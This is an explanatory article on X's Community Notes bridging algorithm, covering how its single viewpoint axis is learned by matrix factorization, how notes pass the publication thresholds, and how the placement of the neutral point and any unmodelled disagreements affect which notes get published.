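# The Single Viewpoint Axis in Community Notes-Style Bridging Algorithms and the Disagreements It Misses

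## What Community Notes does and what bridging means

Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging, which means ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree rather than by total approval.

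To apply the rule, X has to identify which raters usually disagree. Its algorithm does this by comparing their past ratings, without asking about their politics. It places every rater and every note on one line, so that raters who judge notes alike sit close together. In the United States, the line runs roughly from the political left to the political right.

### The life of a note

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a post on X claimed that 30 people in San Diego had registered to vote illegally, using mailbox addresses at a UPS store. A note beneath the post explained that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development. The example comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), which covers media watchdog NewsGuard's check of false election posts.

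Contributors are users who have signed up to the program. They need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Newcomers can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them once their ratings have matched the crowd's eventual verdict often enough, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). To write a note, a contributor answers a few multiple-choice questions about what is wrong with the post, then types the correction, nearly always with a link to a source. Since 2025 X has also let AI programs write notes, which go to the same human raters.

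At first only other contributors can see the note. They can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful and tick reasons. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues on the company's own team, reported that most raters in the early years came across notes while scrolling through Twitter as usual, so people who followed a post's author were more likely than others to rate the notes on it. The raters of any one note are therefore not a random sample of contributors.

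Once a note has at least five ratings, the algorithm can label it "Currently Rated Helpful", which publishes it directly under the post for every reader, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful", which rejects it. Notes in between keep the label "Needs More Ratings" and stay hidden from the public. X's staff do not choose which notes are published. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues said that they have no button for promoting or demoting a single note, though X can still act against one that breaks platform rules. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can refit the model and check what it does.

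Notes that do get published can appear fairly quickly. In early 2025, half of published notes appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, and half within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*).

Most notes are never published. The label "Needs More Ratings" is a little misleading because it covers two different situations, which Purnell (2026) separates in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Some notes have attracted too few raters. Others have dozens of ratings, perhaps mostly favorable, but the favorable ones come mainly from one side. Readers of the post see no correction in either case. NewsGuard checked 189 false election posts and found that 13 carried a note. One post in the sample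 presented a two-hour extension of voting hours in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud. It stood for more than seven months without a note and gathered over 270,000 views. A post could lack a note for any reason, from nobody writing one to raters splitting over it, so NewsGuard's count doesn't show how many posts went uncorrected because of the publication rule.

### Why Twitter gave up the majority vote

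The system began on January 25, 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for users in the United States. It had 500 participants on the first day, and its notes appeared only on a separate site. The Inquirer's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation* reported at the time that Keith Coleman, who led the product, already hoped to put notes on tweets when there was "consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors". But under the first rule, a note simply needed at least 84% of its ratings to be favorable.

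The 84% threshold ignores who the raters are. Contributors tended to mark notes by political allies as Helpful and notes by opponents as Not Helpful, so a note could clear the threshold if one camp reached it first, whether by chance or by arrangement. Outside researchers soon pointed out that coordinated groups could exploit this. The team made the problem worse by publishing all its data and code, because anyone planning such an attack could work out exactly how many votes it would take.

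Wojcik and colleagues compared the 84% rule with several alternatives in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users. Some respondents saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. Notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, no better than the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree. Readers also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans.

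The 41% figure probably overstates the algorithm's effect somewhat. The survey covered only 38 notes, and the team used it to choose the algorithm, so some of the chosen algorithm's lead may have been luck. A larger survey in April 2022, with new notes, put its effect at about 26% but did not include the old rule for comparison. The case for the change rests as much on the reasoning about one-sided voting as on these numbers.

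Twitter switched to bridging on February 28, 2022. It told raters in a banner that note statuses "aren't reached by majority rule" and now required agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed before. Bertani and colleagues found that a smaller share of notes received a verdict under the new rule than under the old one.

### What counts as bridging

Suppose 80 people from one political camp and 20 from another rate two notes. The first note gets favorable ratings from 80% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, for a total of 66. The second gets favorable ratings from 60% of each camp, for a total of 60. A vote count ranks the first note higher, but bridging ranks the second higher because the first has little support in the small camp.

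One simple way to turn this into a score is to take each note's approval rate in the camp that likes it less. The first note then scores 10% and the second 60%. This score doesn't depend on how many raters come from each camp. With fifty raters from each, the first note's total drops from 66 to 45 although nobody has changed their mind, while its score stays at 10%. Community Notes has the same aim but uses a different calculation, and 60% approval in each camp would not necessarily be enough for publication.

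Such a score does not directly measure truth, so a false note can pass if it pleases both camps. An accurate note can also fail because one camp resents it, an outcome the people who built the system accept. Jay Baxter, its lead machine learning engineer, argued in the interview that raters who have often disagreed tend to agree only on accurate notes. Coleman added that a correct note will not inform the half of the audience that considers it unfair, and may reduce trust in the whole system.

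Publication rates vary widely by subject. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation were published. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the share was 6.9% for notes about the election, compared with 14.7% for all US notes in the same weeks. Some of those election notes were surely bad, though we can't tell from these figures how many. But accuracy is clearly not enough to get a note published. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a contributor who built a bot to write election notes complains that accurate, neutrally worded corrections may still fail to persuade raters.

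*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) extends the idea beyond fact-checking to anything that directs people's attention, including social media feeds, online consultations and human facilitators. Most feeds rank posts by expected engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. A post can rank highly by delighting one side and infuriating the other. Bridging-based ranking would instead put posts that both sides like at the top. Ovadya and Thorburn want to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" so that people can argue productively, and they state explicitly that this does not require everyone to believe the same things.

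Mutual understanding is hard to measure, so a ranking system needs a stand-in for it. Community Notes uses what some researchers call diverse approval, in which an item wins support from people who would normally disagree with its author. These researchers consider it a promising heuristic but say the evidence for it is limited. A published note that both camps rated helpful may not improve relations between them.

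### Finding the camps

The example with 100 raters assumed that each rater's camp was known, as it is in some systems. One research group identified Twitter users who described themselves as Democrats or Republicans, then built a "bi-partisanship leaderboard" of accounts with tweets that members of both parties had liked.

Other systems infer the camps from behavior. Polis, an open-source tool used in public consultations in Taiwan, asks participants to agree or disagree with one another's statements. It sorts people into two to five groups by how they vote, then highlights statements with support across the groups. Community Notes also works from behavior alone, but it gives each rater a position on a continuous line, the viewpoint axis, instead of sorting raters into groups.

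Because Community Notes infers its viewpoint axis from ratings, X can run the same code on ratings from any country. A system that relies on party labels needs a label for every rater, and "Democrat" and "Republican" don't apply in Japan. But X gives up control over which disagreement counts. Whoever built the leaderboard chose the party divide deliberately. In Community Notes, the axis is whatever pattern best accounts for the ratings, and people have to work out afterwards what it represents. Its meaning may change if the raters or the subjects they argue about change.

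### Growth and present size

After 45 weeks, Birdwatch had 15,368 notes by 2,558 writers. Twitter began showing published notes to all its US users in October 2022 and to users worldwide that December. The worldwide release came shortly after Elon Musk bought the company and around the time Birdwatch was renamed Community Notes. Contributors in other countries joined in stages over 2023 and 2024. Meta has since started building its own version.

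Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) give the most recent full count in *Two Fault Lines*, using X's public data, which they downloaded on June 14, 2026. They kept notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least ten notes, which left 2.33 million notes, 1.07 million raters and about 213 million ratings. X had published 10.85% of the notes.

Other counts are similar. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of all notes up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, 12% had been published, 3% had been rejected and 85% had no verdict. For September 2025 to March 2026, Purnell reports that 8.9% of notes by people and 18.0% of notes by AI writers were published. These studies count different sets of notes, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend. Within a single study, there do seem to be trends that differ by language. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis in which the published share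 of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

So roughly nine in ten notes are not shown publicly. Many of them have too few raters. For the rest, the outcome depends heavily on what the algorithm counts as agreement between people who usually disagree, and it measures that agreement along only one viewpoint axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos give a reason to worry about relying on a single left-right line. Two people can share a position on that line and still differ sharply in how much they trust public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. If both find the same note about a vaccine helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but their agreement looks like agreement between like-minded people if only their left-right positions are considered. A note may also please both left and right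 while dividing people who trust institutions from people who don't. The system handles the left-right division in the United States, but there is no guarantee that this is the only division that matters there, let alone in the rest of the world.

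## How the algorithm learns one viewpoint axis from ratings

The algorithm starts from a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. In the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, this table has about 2.5 trillion cells, and fewer than one in 10,000 contains a rating. The algorithm records each rating as 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful or 0 for Not Helpful. It then finds a few numbers for each rater and each note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. This technique, matrix factorization, comes from recommender systems, which use it to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers.

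### The formula

To predict how rater u will rate note n, the model adds four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is a single number for the whole system. It reflects how favorable ratings are in general.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, a measure of leniency. Someone who marks almost everything Helpful has a high one.
- i_n is the note intercept. It is high when a note gets better ratings than its raters' leniency and viewpoints would lead one to expect.
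- f_u·f_n is the rater factor times the note factor, that is, the rater's position on the viewpoint axis times the note's. The product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Suppose μ = 0.5, a slightly lenient rater has i_u = 0.1, and a fairly good note has i_n = 0.2. If the rater is at 0.8 on the axis and the note is at −0.25, the product of their positions is −0.2 and the predicted rating is 0.6, a little better than Somewhat Helpful. For an equally lenient rater at −0.8, the product is +0.2 and the predicted rating is 1.0.

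A streaming service would use the product f_u·f_n to pick films close to the customer's own position. Community Notes uses it to identify approval that comes from like-minded people, which does not count toward publishing a note. What counts is i_n, the approval left over once the model has allowed for leniency and for one axis of disagreement. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes this as separating ideology from note quality, though "quality" overstates what this leftover approval measures.

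### Fitting the numbers

Nobody supplies any of these numbers in advance. The algorithm chooses them all together, so as to make the following total, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalize large values, with μ penalized as one of the intercepts. Without these penalties, a few people's moods could give a note with five ratings an extreme score. Andreou and Sirivianos apply the penalty once per rater and once per note, however many ratings each has, and report that this matches X's code. The values for raters and notes with few ratings therefore stay closer to zero, and move away from it as ratings accumulate.

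Some published descriptions give the first part as a logistic loss, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes, instead of squared error. The evidence for squared error is stronger. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) calculates its note scores with X's own code and gives the squared version with the same two penalties. Andreou and Sirivianos also use squared error in their reconstruction.

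The computer fits the model through repeated small corrections. It gives every rater and note a starting position, compares the predictions with the ratings, and adjusts all the numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. Suppose a note starts slightly on the positive side. Raters who liked it more than predicted move in the positive direction, and those who disliked it move in the negative direction. On the next pass, other notes that the positive raters liked also move toward the positive side. After many passes, people who judge notes alike end up at the same end of the line. Andreou and Sirivianos made 300 passes over the full public data in about three hours on a single graphics processor, so outsiders can repeat the fitting without much hardware.

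X's own procedure has several rounds and begins by leaving out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. Some groups of raters hardly ever rate the same notes, so the data give little basis for placing these groups relative to each other. The positive end of the axis for one group may therefore match the negative end for another, and the match can change from one run to the next. To prevent this, X first fits the model to notes that got at least 75% of their ratings from one fixed group of raters, then uses the result as the starting point for everyone else.

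After this fit, X drops raters with a poor record. One requirement for staying in is that a rater's ratings made before the verdict matched it on about two-thirds of notes. The algorithm then refits the model to the remaining ratings. Goyal and colleagues criticize the model for giving all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. The filter only partly addresses this criticism, because a careful rater still counts no more than a careless one who barely meets the requirements.

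In the last round, the algorithm holds the raters' positions fixed and recalculates only the notes' numbers.

### How shared approval reaches the intercept

The last round is simple enough to do by hand. Let μ be 0.5, give every rater average leniency, and put the raters in two camps, one at +1 and the other at −1. Ignore the penalties for now. The predicted rating of a note is 0.5 + i_n + f_n in the positive camp and 0.5 + i_n − f_n in the negative camp. With two unknowns and two camps, the model can match both camps' average ratings exactly:

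i_n = (average of the two camps' average ratings) − 0.5

f_n = half the gap between the two camps' average ratings

A note that everyone marks Helpful averages 1 in both camps, so its intercept is 0.5 and its factor is 0. If only the positive camp marks the note Helpful, it averages 1 in that camp and 0 in the other, so its intercept is 0 and its factor is 0.5. If only the negative camp marks it Helpful, the factor is −0.5.

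Neither formula includes the number of raters in each camp, so a camp of 80 has no more influence on the intercept than a camp of 20. This is how the model avoids the weakness of a vote count, but it works only if zero lies midway between the camps.

The formulas also show that the intercept averages the two camps' ratings instead of using the less favorable one, so enthusiasm in one camp can make up for some coolness in the other. The publication threshold determines how much.

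The penalties matter most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose a note has five ratings, all Helpful and all from the positive camp. These ratings can't show whether the note is good (an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0) or merely partisan (an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5), because both fit perfectly, as does any combination in between that adds up to 0.5. The algorithm picks the combination with the smallest total penalty. Since the intercept penalty is five times heavier, the factor ends up five times as large as the intercept, at about 0.41 and 0.08 respectively. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.25.

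The algorithm attributes most of the approval to viewpoint until the other camp has rated the note. If five raters at −1 then also mark it Helpful, viewpoint can no longer explain the ratings, so the note's factor falls to 0 and its intercept rises toward 0.5. The Birdwatch team chose the unequal penalties out of caution, because they preferred delaying a good note rated by only one side to publishing a partisan one.

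### The publication tests

To be published, most notes must have an intercept of at least about 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. X raises the minimum intercept to 0.50 when critical raters repeatedly select the same reason for finding a note unhelpful.

One-sided notes are harder to reject. For most notes, X's basic rule is to reject a note if its intercept falls below −0.05 − 0.8 × |f_n|, where |f_n| is the size of the note factor. The limit is −0.05 for a note with a factor of 0 and −0.45 for a note with a factor of 0.5. X can also reject a note after adding imaginary raters with extreme positions and recalculating the intercept to see how high it could go.

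Here is how the basic tests would treat six notes in the two-camp example:

| Approval in each camp | Note intercept | Size of note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0.50 | 0 | Published |
| 100% and 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 | Just published |
| 60% and 60% | 0.10 | 0 | No verdict |
| 80% and 10% | −0.05 | 0.35 | No verdict |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.50 | No verdict |
| 10% and 10% | −0.40 | 0 | Rejected |

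An intercept of 0.40 requires average approval of 90% across the two camps, so even a note with unanimous support in one camp needs 80% in the other. A note that 60% of each camp likes has bridged the divide in a sense, but it falls far short of this threshold and gets no verdict. Notes that one camp loves and the other hates also get no verdict.

Actual intercepts and viewpoint effects are smaller than those in the table because the penalties pull them toward zero and real raters are less consistent than the imaginary ones. Rater factors of +1 and −1 are also probably too far apart. In a March 2025 version of its guide, X described a model that counts raters as positive above 0.3, negative below −0.3 and neutral in between. Those cutoffs would make little sense if most raters were near +1 or −1.

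The scale affects which notes fail the factor test. With camps at +1 and −1, the test excludes no note with an intercept of at least 0.40, because a factor above 0.10 would push the note's predicted rating above 1. If the camps are instead at +0.2 and −0.2, the note with 100% and 80% approval has a factor of 0.5 and fails the test, even though its ratings are the same.

In practice, the intercept separates published notes from rejected ones much better than the note factor does. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the one-axis model to an earlier selection of 1.57 million notes and compared the results with X's verdicts. In a random pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. It has the higher note factor 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance, which is unsurprising because a note can lean either way and still be popular. When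 the comparison includes notes without a verdict, the figure for the intercept drops to 88%, so a fair number of unpublished notes have intercepts as high as those of published ones.

A note's status can also change as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their Helpful status. Once a note was public, raters with views similar to its writer's gave it more support, while raters with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. The two-camp example shows how this can make a note lose its Helpful status. When the camps' approval rates are 100% and 90%, the intercept is 0.45 and the factor is 0.05. If the second camp's approval drops to 70%, the intercept falls to 0.35 and the factor rises to 0.15.

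X has added some protection against notes that appear and then vanish. A published note keeps its status until its intercept falls 0.01 below the threshold. By March 2025, X was also delaying every note for at least 30 minutes after it first qualified, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicted it would lose its status.

### Why the biggest disagreement takes the axis

So far the two camps were given, but the algorithm has to infer them from the ratings, and raters may disagree about more than one thing. Suppose 100 raters each have two traits, A and B, such as party preference and attitude to official institutions. Half the raters are positive on A and half are negative, and the same is true of B. The traits are independent, so each of the four combinations has 25 raters.

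All 100 raters rate all 100 notes. Trait A determines the ratings on 60 of the notes, with one side marking each note Helpful and the other marking it Not Helpful. Trait B determines the ratings on the other 40 in the same way. For each trait, the positive side marks half of the notes Helpful and the negative side marks the other half Helpful, so all raters are equally lenient. Every note has an approval rate of 50%.

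The model has one position for each rater. If the position stands for trait A, the model predicts all 6,000 ratings on the A notes perfectly. But the people who like a B note are spread evenly over both ends of the line, so the model's best prediction for each of the 4,000 ratings on the B notes is 0.5. If the position stands for trait B, the model predicts those 4,000 ratings perfectly, and its best prediction for each of the other 6,000 is 0.5.

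The model could also combine the two traits by putting raters who are positive on both at one end of the axis, raters who are negative on both at the other, and everyone else at zero. It would then correctly predict how the 50 raters at the ends rate all 100 notes, but it would have no basis for predicting the ratings of the 50 in the middle. That makes 5,000 correct predictions, fewer than the 6,000 from trait A alone.

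The same holds for every other mixture. If the line makes an angle θ with trait A, it explains a share of the disagreement equal to 0.6 × cos²θ + 0.4 × sin²θ. This share is largest when θ is 0 and the line represents trait A alone. The penalties shrink the positions but don't change which line is best. Trait B therefore gets no weight, even though it decides 40% of the ratings, and all 40 B notes get a factor of 0.

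Which disagreement the axis captures depends on the number of ratings about each one. With 40 A notes and 60 B notes, the axis would be pure B, even if the raters and their opinions stayed the same. With 50 of each, every mixture of A and B would fit equally well, and small chance variations in the data would determine the axis's direction. In practice, raters don't rate every note, so a disagreement also gains weight if the notes about it attract more ratings. The calculation does not account for how important a disagreement is or how much harm a false post on the subject could do.

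Real traits are rarely independent. If people who are positive on A also tend to be positive on B, the best line tilts toward B and captures part of both disagreements. A single axis can then fit well even when people disagree about more than one thing. Andreou and Sirivianos point to a similar problem in research on legislatures. When parties are strongly polarized, votes follow party lines, and one dimension summarizes them well even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues.

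The algorithm works without the labels "left" and "right". Swapping the positive and negative ends of the axis for every rater and every note would leave all the predictions unchanged.

### Why X uses only one axis

The formula works with any number of axes. With two, each rater and each note would have two positions, and the model would multiply the rater's position by the note's on each axis and add the products. According to its guide to Community Notes, X fit only one axis to avoid overfitting on what was then a very small dataset, and expected to add more as the data grew.

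A model overfits when it has so many adjustable numbers that it reproduces accidents in the ratings it learned from and therefore predicts new ratings worse. Chuai and colleagues deliberately built an extreme example. To measure how alike raters were, they gave each rater and each note a position on each of 200 axes and removed the penalties. Their model had about 156 million positions to account for fewer than 35 million ratings. It scored 0.962 out of 1 on a standard measure of how accurately it reproduced those ratings. But a model of that size could score highly by memorizing, so the result doesn't show that raters disagree along 200 axes. The researchers wanted a detailed description of past ratings and said they were not trying to predict new ones.

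X's plan to add axes has sometimes been described as if it were an existing feature. Elon Musk claimed that every user has a multidimensional set of parameters "because things are more complicated than simply right or left". In a December 2023 note collected in the public Birdwatch Archive (2023), a contributor replied that the code supported only one dimension, and linked to the code.

The public code is reliable evidence here because X updates it whenever the scoring system changes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, as of 2026, the guide still gave overfitting as the reason for using one axis and still said that X expected to add more. X had meanwhile added separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, but each of these also has a single axis.

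The number of notes has grown more than a hundredfold since Birdwatch's first year, so the dataset is no longer small. A second axis would add one number for each rater and each note, about 3.4 million in all. There are more than 60 ratings for each added number, so the original reason for using only one axis looks weak for the system as a whole.

The objection that ratings are too sparse to support a second axis is stronger for individual notes. A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and many notes have only a handful. Five ratings are little evidence for estimating a note's intercept and its position on one axis, let alone on two. Penalties can keep poorly supported positions near zero, but X would still have to check that its verdicts on such notes remained reliable.

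X would also need to redo its publication tests. The thresholds of 0.40 and 0.5 are for a model with one axis, and adding a second could change many notes' scores. X would have to decide whether to limit how far a note can lean on each axis separately or on both combined, and what to do with notes that pass today but would fail under the new rule.

For a streaming service, the number of axes is a technical setting, and the best number is the one that predicts customers' tastes most accurately. In Community Notes, as Andreou and Sirivianos point out, this number determines how many kinds of disagreement the publication rule can take into account. A second axis might improve the average prediction only slightly and still change which notes are published.

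## Where the neutral point of the axis falls

The two-camp example placed zero midway between the camps. The position of zero matters because the viewpoint term vanishes for a rater there, so the model predicts that rater's verdict from leniency and the note intercept alone. The intercept is in effect an estimate of how someone at zero would judge the note. The algorithm has no independent information about who is neutral, although Andreou and Sirivianos call zero the neutral midpoint of the axis and X treats it the same way. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone cannot supply this information and works out where the algorithm puts zero.

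### The same ratings with a different zero

Suppose that every note has a true quality and every rater a true position, and ignore leniency and the general level of ratings. The formula then becomes:

rating = quality + rater's position × note's leaning

Gamba and colleagues use an example with three raters, at −0.5 (left), 0 (neutral) and 2 (far right). Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left, at −1. Note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right, at +1. Ratings in this example can go below 0 or above 1.

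| Rater's position | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

The neutral rater's ratings equal the true qualities, so that rater correctly prefers A.

An analyst who sees only the six ratings might assume that a person at 1 on this scale is neutral, and so subtract 1 from every rater's position. To keep the ratings the same, the analyst must also add each note's leaning to its quality.

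| Where zero is | Rater positions | Quality of A | Quality of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original place | −0.5, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Moved to 1 | −1.5, −1, 1 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

The left-wing rater's rating of A is still 1.3, now calculated as −0.2 + (−1.5 × −1). The other five ratings also stay the same, but B now looks much better than A.

For any table of ratings, the zero point can move without changing the predicted ratings. If zero moves by γ, a rater at u moves to u − γ, and a note with quality q and leaning v gets a new quality of q + γv. The predicted rating is then (q + γv) + (u − γ)v, which simplifies to the original q + uv. In the example, the order of the notes by quality reverses once γ exceeds 0.1, the gap in quality (0.2) divided by the gap in leaning (2).

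Gamba and colleagues conclude that for any two notes with different leanings, some shift of the zero point reverses their order without changing any rating. A method that uses only ratings must give the same order with or without the shift, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help, because the shift would leave those unchanged too.

The model's parameters can also be changed in other ways that leave the fit the same, but these changes don't affect the order of the notes. For example, doubling every rater's position and halving every note's leaves both the predicted ratings and the intercepts as they were. Goyal and colleagues propose an alternative to X's model that gives some raters more influence than others. It also has many equivalent fits, and they use penalties and sign restrictions to select one. Such conventions make the results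 repeatable, but they don't ensure that the zero point is neutral.

### How the penalties choose a zero

Every choice of zero fits the ratings equally well, so the penalties in X's algorithm determine which one it returns. The penalty on rater positions is smallest when the positions center on zero, so it pulls zero toward the average rater. But moving zero also adds γv to every note's quality, which usually makes the intercepts larger and so increases the penalty on them.

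Gamba and colleagues calculate where the two forces balance. They assume that ratings follow the formula exactly, that raters differ in position, and that the notes' leanings and qualities are unrelated and each average zero. They also assume that the penalties are very small compared with the prediction errors they are traded against. Leniency can vary if it is unrelated to viewpoint and cancels out on average against the general level of ratings. Under these conditions, zero falls at a fixed fraction of the way from true neutral to the average rater, and that fraction is always strictly between 0 and 1.

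The algorithm therefore recovers the correct order for every possible set of notes only if the average rater is neutral. If raters lean to one side on average, it can still order some sets correctly, particularly when the notes differ a lot in quality and little in leaning. Gamba and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a majority vote gives the correct answer if the voters are unbiased on average.

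In the example, the average rater is at 0.5. With equal penalties on positions and intercepts, the formula puts zero at about 0.26. Note A then scores 0.54 and note B 0.86, so the algorithm ranks the worse note first. Note A is both better and left-leaning, which slightly violates the assumption that quality is unrelated to leaning. Allowing for this moves zero to about 0.31, but the algorithm still ranks note B first.

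### A partial return to the vote count

If zero fell exactly at the average rater, the intercepts would rank notes by their average ratings, which is the vote count that bridging was meant to replace. A zero partway to the average rater produces a ranking between that one and a bridging ranking.

The earlier example with 80 people in one camp and 20 in the other shows the effect. Place the large camp at +1 and the small one at −1, so that the average rater is at 0.6. One note had 80% approval in the large camp and 10% in the small one, and the other had 60% in both. Their intercepts depend on zero as follows:

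| Where zero falls | Note with 80% and 10% | Note with 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the camps | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.3, halfway to the average rater | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, at the average rater | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With zero at 0.3, the partisan note narrows the gap but still ranks second. At 0.6 it ranks first, as it did in the simple vote count.

The publication threshold also becomes unequal. With zero at 0.3, a note that the large camp supports unanimously needs about 71% approval in the small camp, instead of 80%, while a note that the small camp supports unanimously needs about 85% approval in the large camp.

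If there is no true neutral point, the average rater may be as good a standard as any, an argument Gamba and colleagues take seriously. Ranking notes from the average rater's position maximizes the raters' average satisfaction, whether or not quality is related to leaning. But this serves the wider public only if the raters are representative of it, and they are volunteers. X also describes published notes as ones that people with different views find helpful, which is a different standard from the average volunteer's satisfaction.

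### How far X's own penalties move zero

X's heavier penalty on intercepts also helps to hold zero closer to neutral. When the average rater is not far from neutral, the formula for the fraction simplifies to approximately:

fraction = 1 / (1 + k × √(notes ÷ raters) × d)

Here k is the intercept penalty divided by the position penalty, and d is the typical amount by which viewpoint raises or lowers a rating. X's k is 5, and the June 2026 data have about 2.2 notes per rater. Zero falls about 40% of the way to the average rater if d is 0.2 on X's scale from 0 to 1, and about 25% of the way if d is 0.4. Each rater counts equally in the average, regardless of how many notes they have rated. These are rough illustrations, since X's filters and additional rounds of fitting could change the result.

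Raising the intercept penalty further would not reliably solve the problem. It would shrink all the intercepts, eventually making them useless for deciding what to publish. It would also push zero toward the point where intercepts have no overall relationship with leaning. That point is neutral only if quality is unrelated to leaning. If notes that lean one way are more accurate on average, a heavy penalty removes that difference as if it were bias. We can't tell from the ratings whether quality is related to leaning on X.

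X's filtering of raters could also shift the zero point, because it changes who is in the average. Raters stay in partly by matching the eventual verdicts on notes. If zero is shifted toward the larger camp, the verdicts probably favor that camp, and its members may find it easier to stay in. Gamba and colleagues leave this kind of feedback for later work.

### Simulations, and what happens when the formula is wrong

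The true quality of real notes is unknown, so Gamba and colleagues tested their result on simulated data. Each run had 101 raters and 100 notes. They varied the average rater's position from −2 to 2, gave individual raters a typical spread of 1 around it, and added random noise to the ratings. A note's quality was independent of its leaning.

With equal penalties, zero moved about half as far as the average rater when the average was close to neutral, and by a smaller fraction when it was far from neutral. With the average at 2, the theory predicted a zero of 0.80, and two measurement methods gave 0.72 and 0.78. The penalties also affected zero as predicted. With the average still at 2, raising k from 0.1 to 10 lowered the zero measured by one of these methods from 1.69 to 0.04.

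Changing the average leaning of the notes, by contrast, did not systematically shift the zero point. In this model, having many more notes from one side than the other is therefore not enough to move it if the raters remain balanced.

To measure the effect of a misplaced zero, the researchers selected the ten notes with the highest intercepts and compared their total true quality with that of the ten best notes. The total was 0.7% lower when the average rater was neutral and 21% lower when the average rater was 2 units from neutral in either direction. The 21% figure is not an estimate for X, because it comes from an extremely lopsided pool, with about 98% of raters on the same side of neutral.

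They then generated ratings in three ways that the model doesn't allow for:

| How viewpoint affects the ratings | Shortfall with a neutral average | Shortfall with the average 2 units away |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 0.7% | 21% |
| Raters prefer notes close to their own position | 14% | 16% |
| An extra effect grows with the size of both positions | 12% | 50% |
| A second, hidden disagreement also affects ratings | 0.5% | 44% |

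The zero point followed the average rater in all of these tests. But when raters preferred notes close to their own position, or when strong positions had an extra effect, a neutral average no longer guaranteed a nearly correct selection, so balancing the rater pool would not be enough.

The hidden disagreement did almost no harm in a balanced pool, but it roughly doubled the shortfall in a lopsided one. The simulated raters were balanced on the hidden disagreement, so this test doesn't cover a pool that leans one way on it. Fitting a second axis would not locate the neutral point, because each axis has its own zero, and the ratings can't determine where any of them falls. Gamba and colleagues prove that this ambiguity extends to any number of axes. Their formula for where zero falls applies only to a single axis, because with more axes the position of each zero can depend on the others.

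*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also uses simulated ratings. It reports that the algorithm is highly sensitive to polarization and to raters favoring their own side, and that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. This adds separate support for the worry about lopsided rater pools, although a misplaced neutral point is only one possible cause of such errors.

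### Ways to pin down the neutral point

X could require high approval from raters on each side separately. In Gamba and colleagues' model, a note can satisfy both sides only if its quality is high and its leaning is small. Moving the axis's zero point changes a note's intercept by γ times its leaning, so it hardly affects a note with a small leaning. In their three-rater example, neither note would qualify, because the left-wing rater gives note B only 0.1 and the far-right rater gives note A −1.2.

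This rule still needs a dividing line, but not a precise one. If raters form two well-separated camps, any line in the gap between them sorts everyone the same way. The 80% and 10% note would fail in the small camp whether the line was at 0 or at 0.3. Raters near the middle are harder to sort, because a small shift in the line can move them to the other side.

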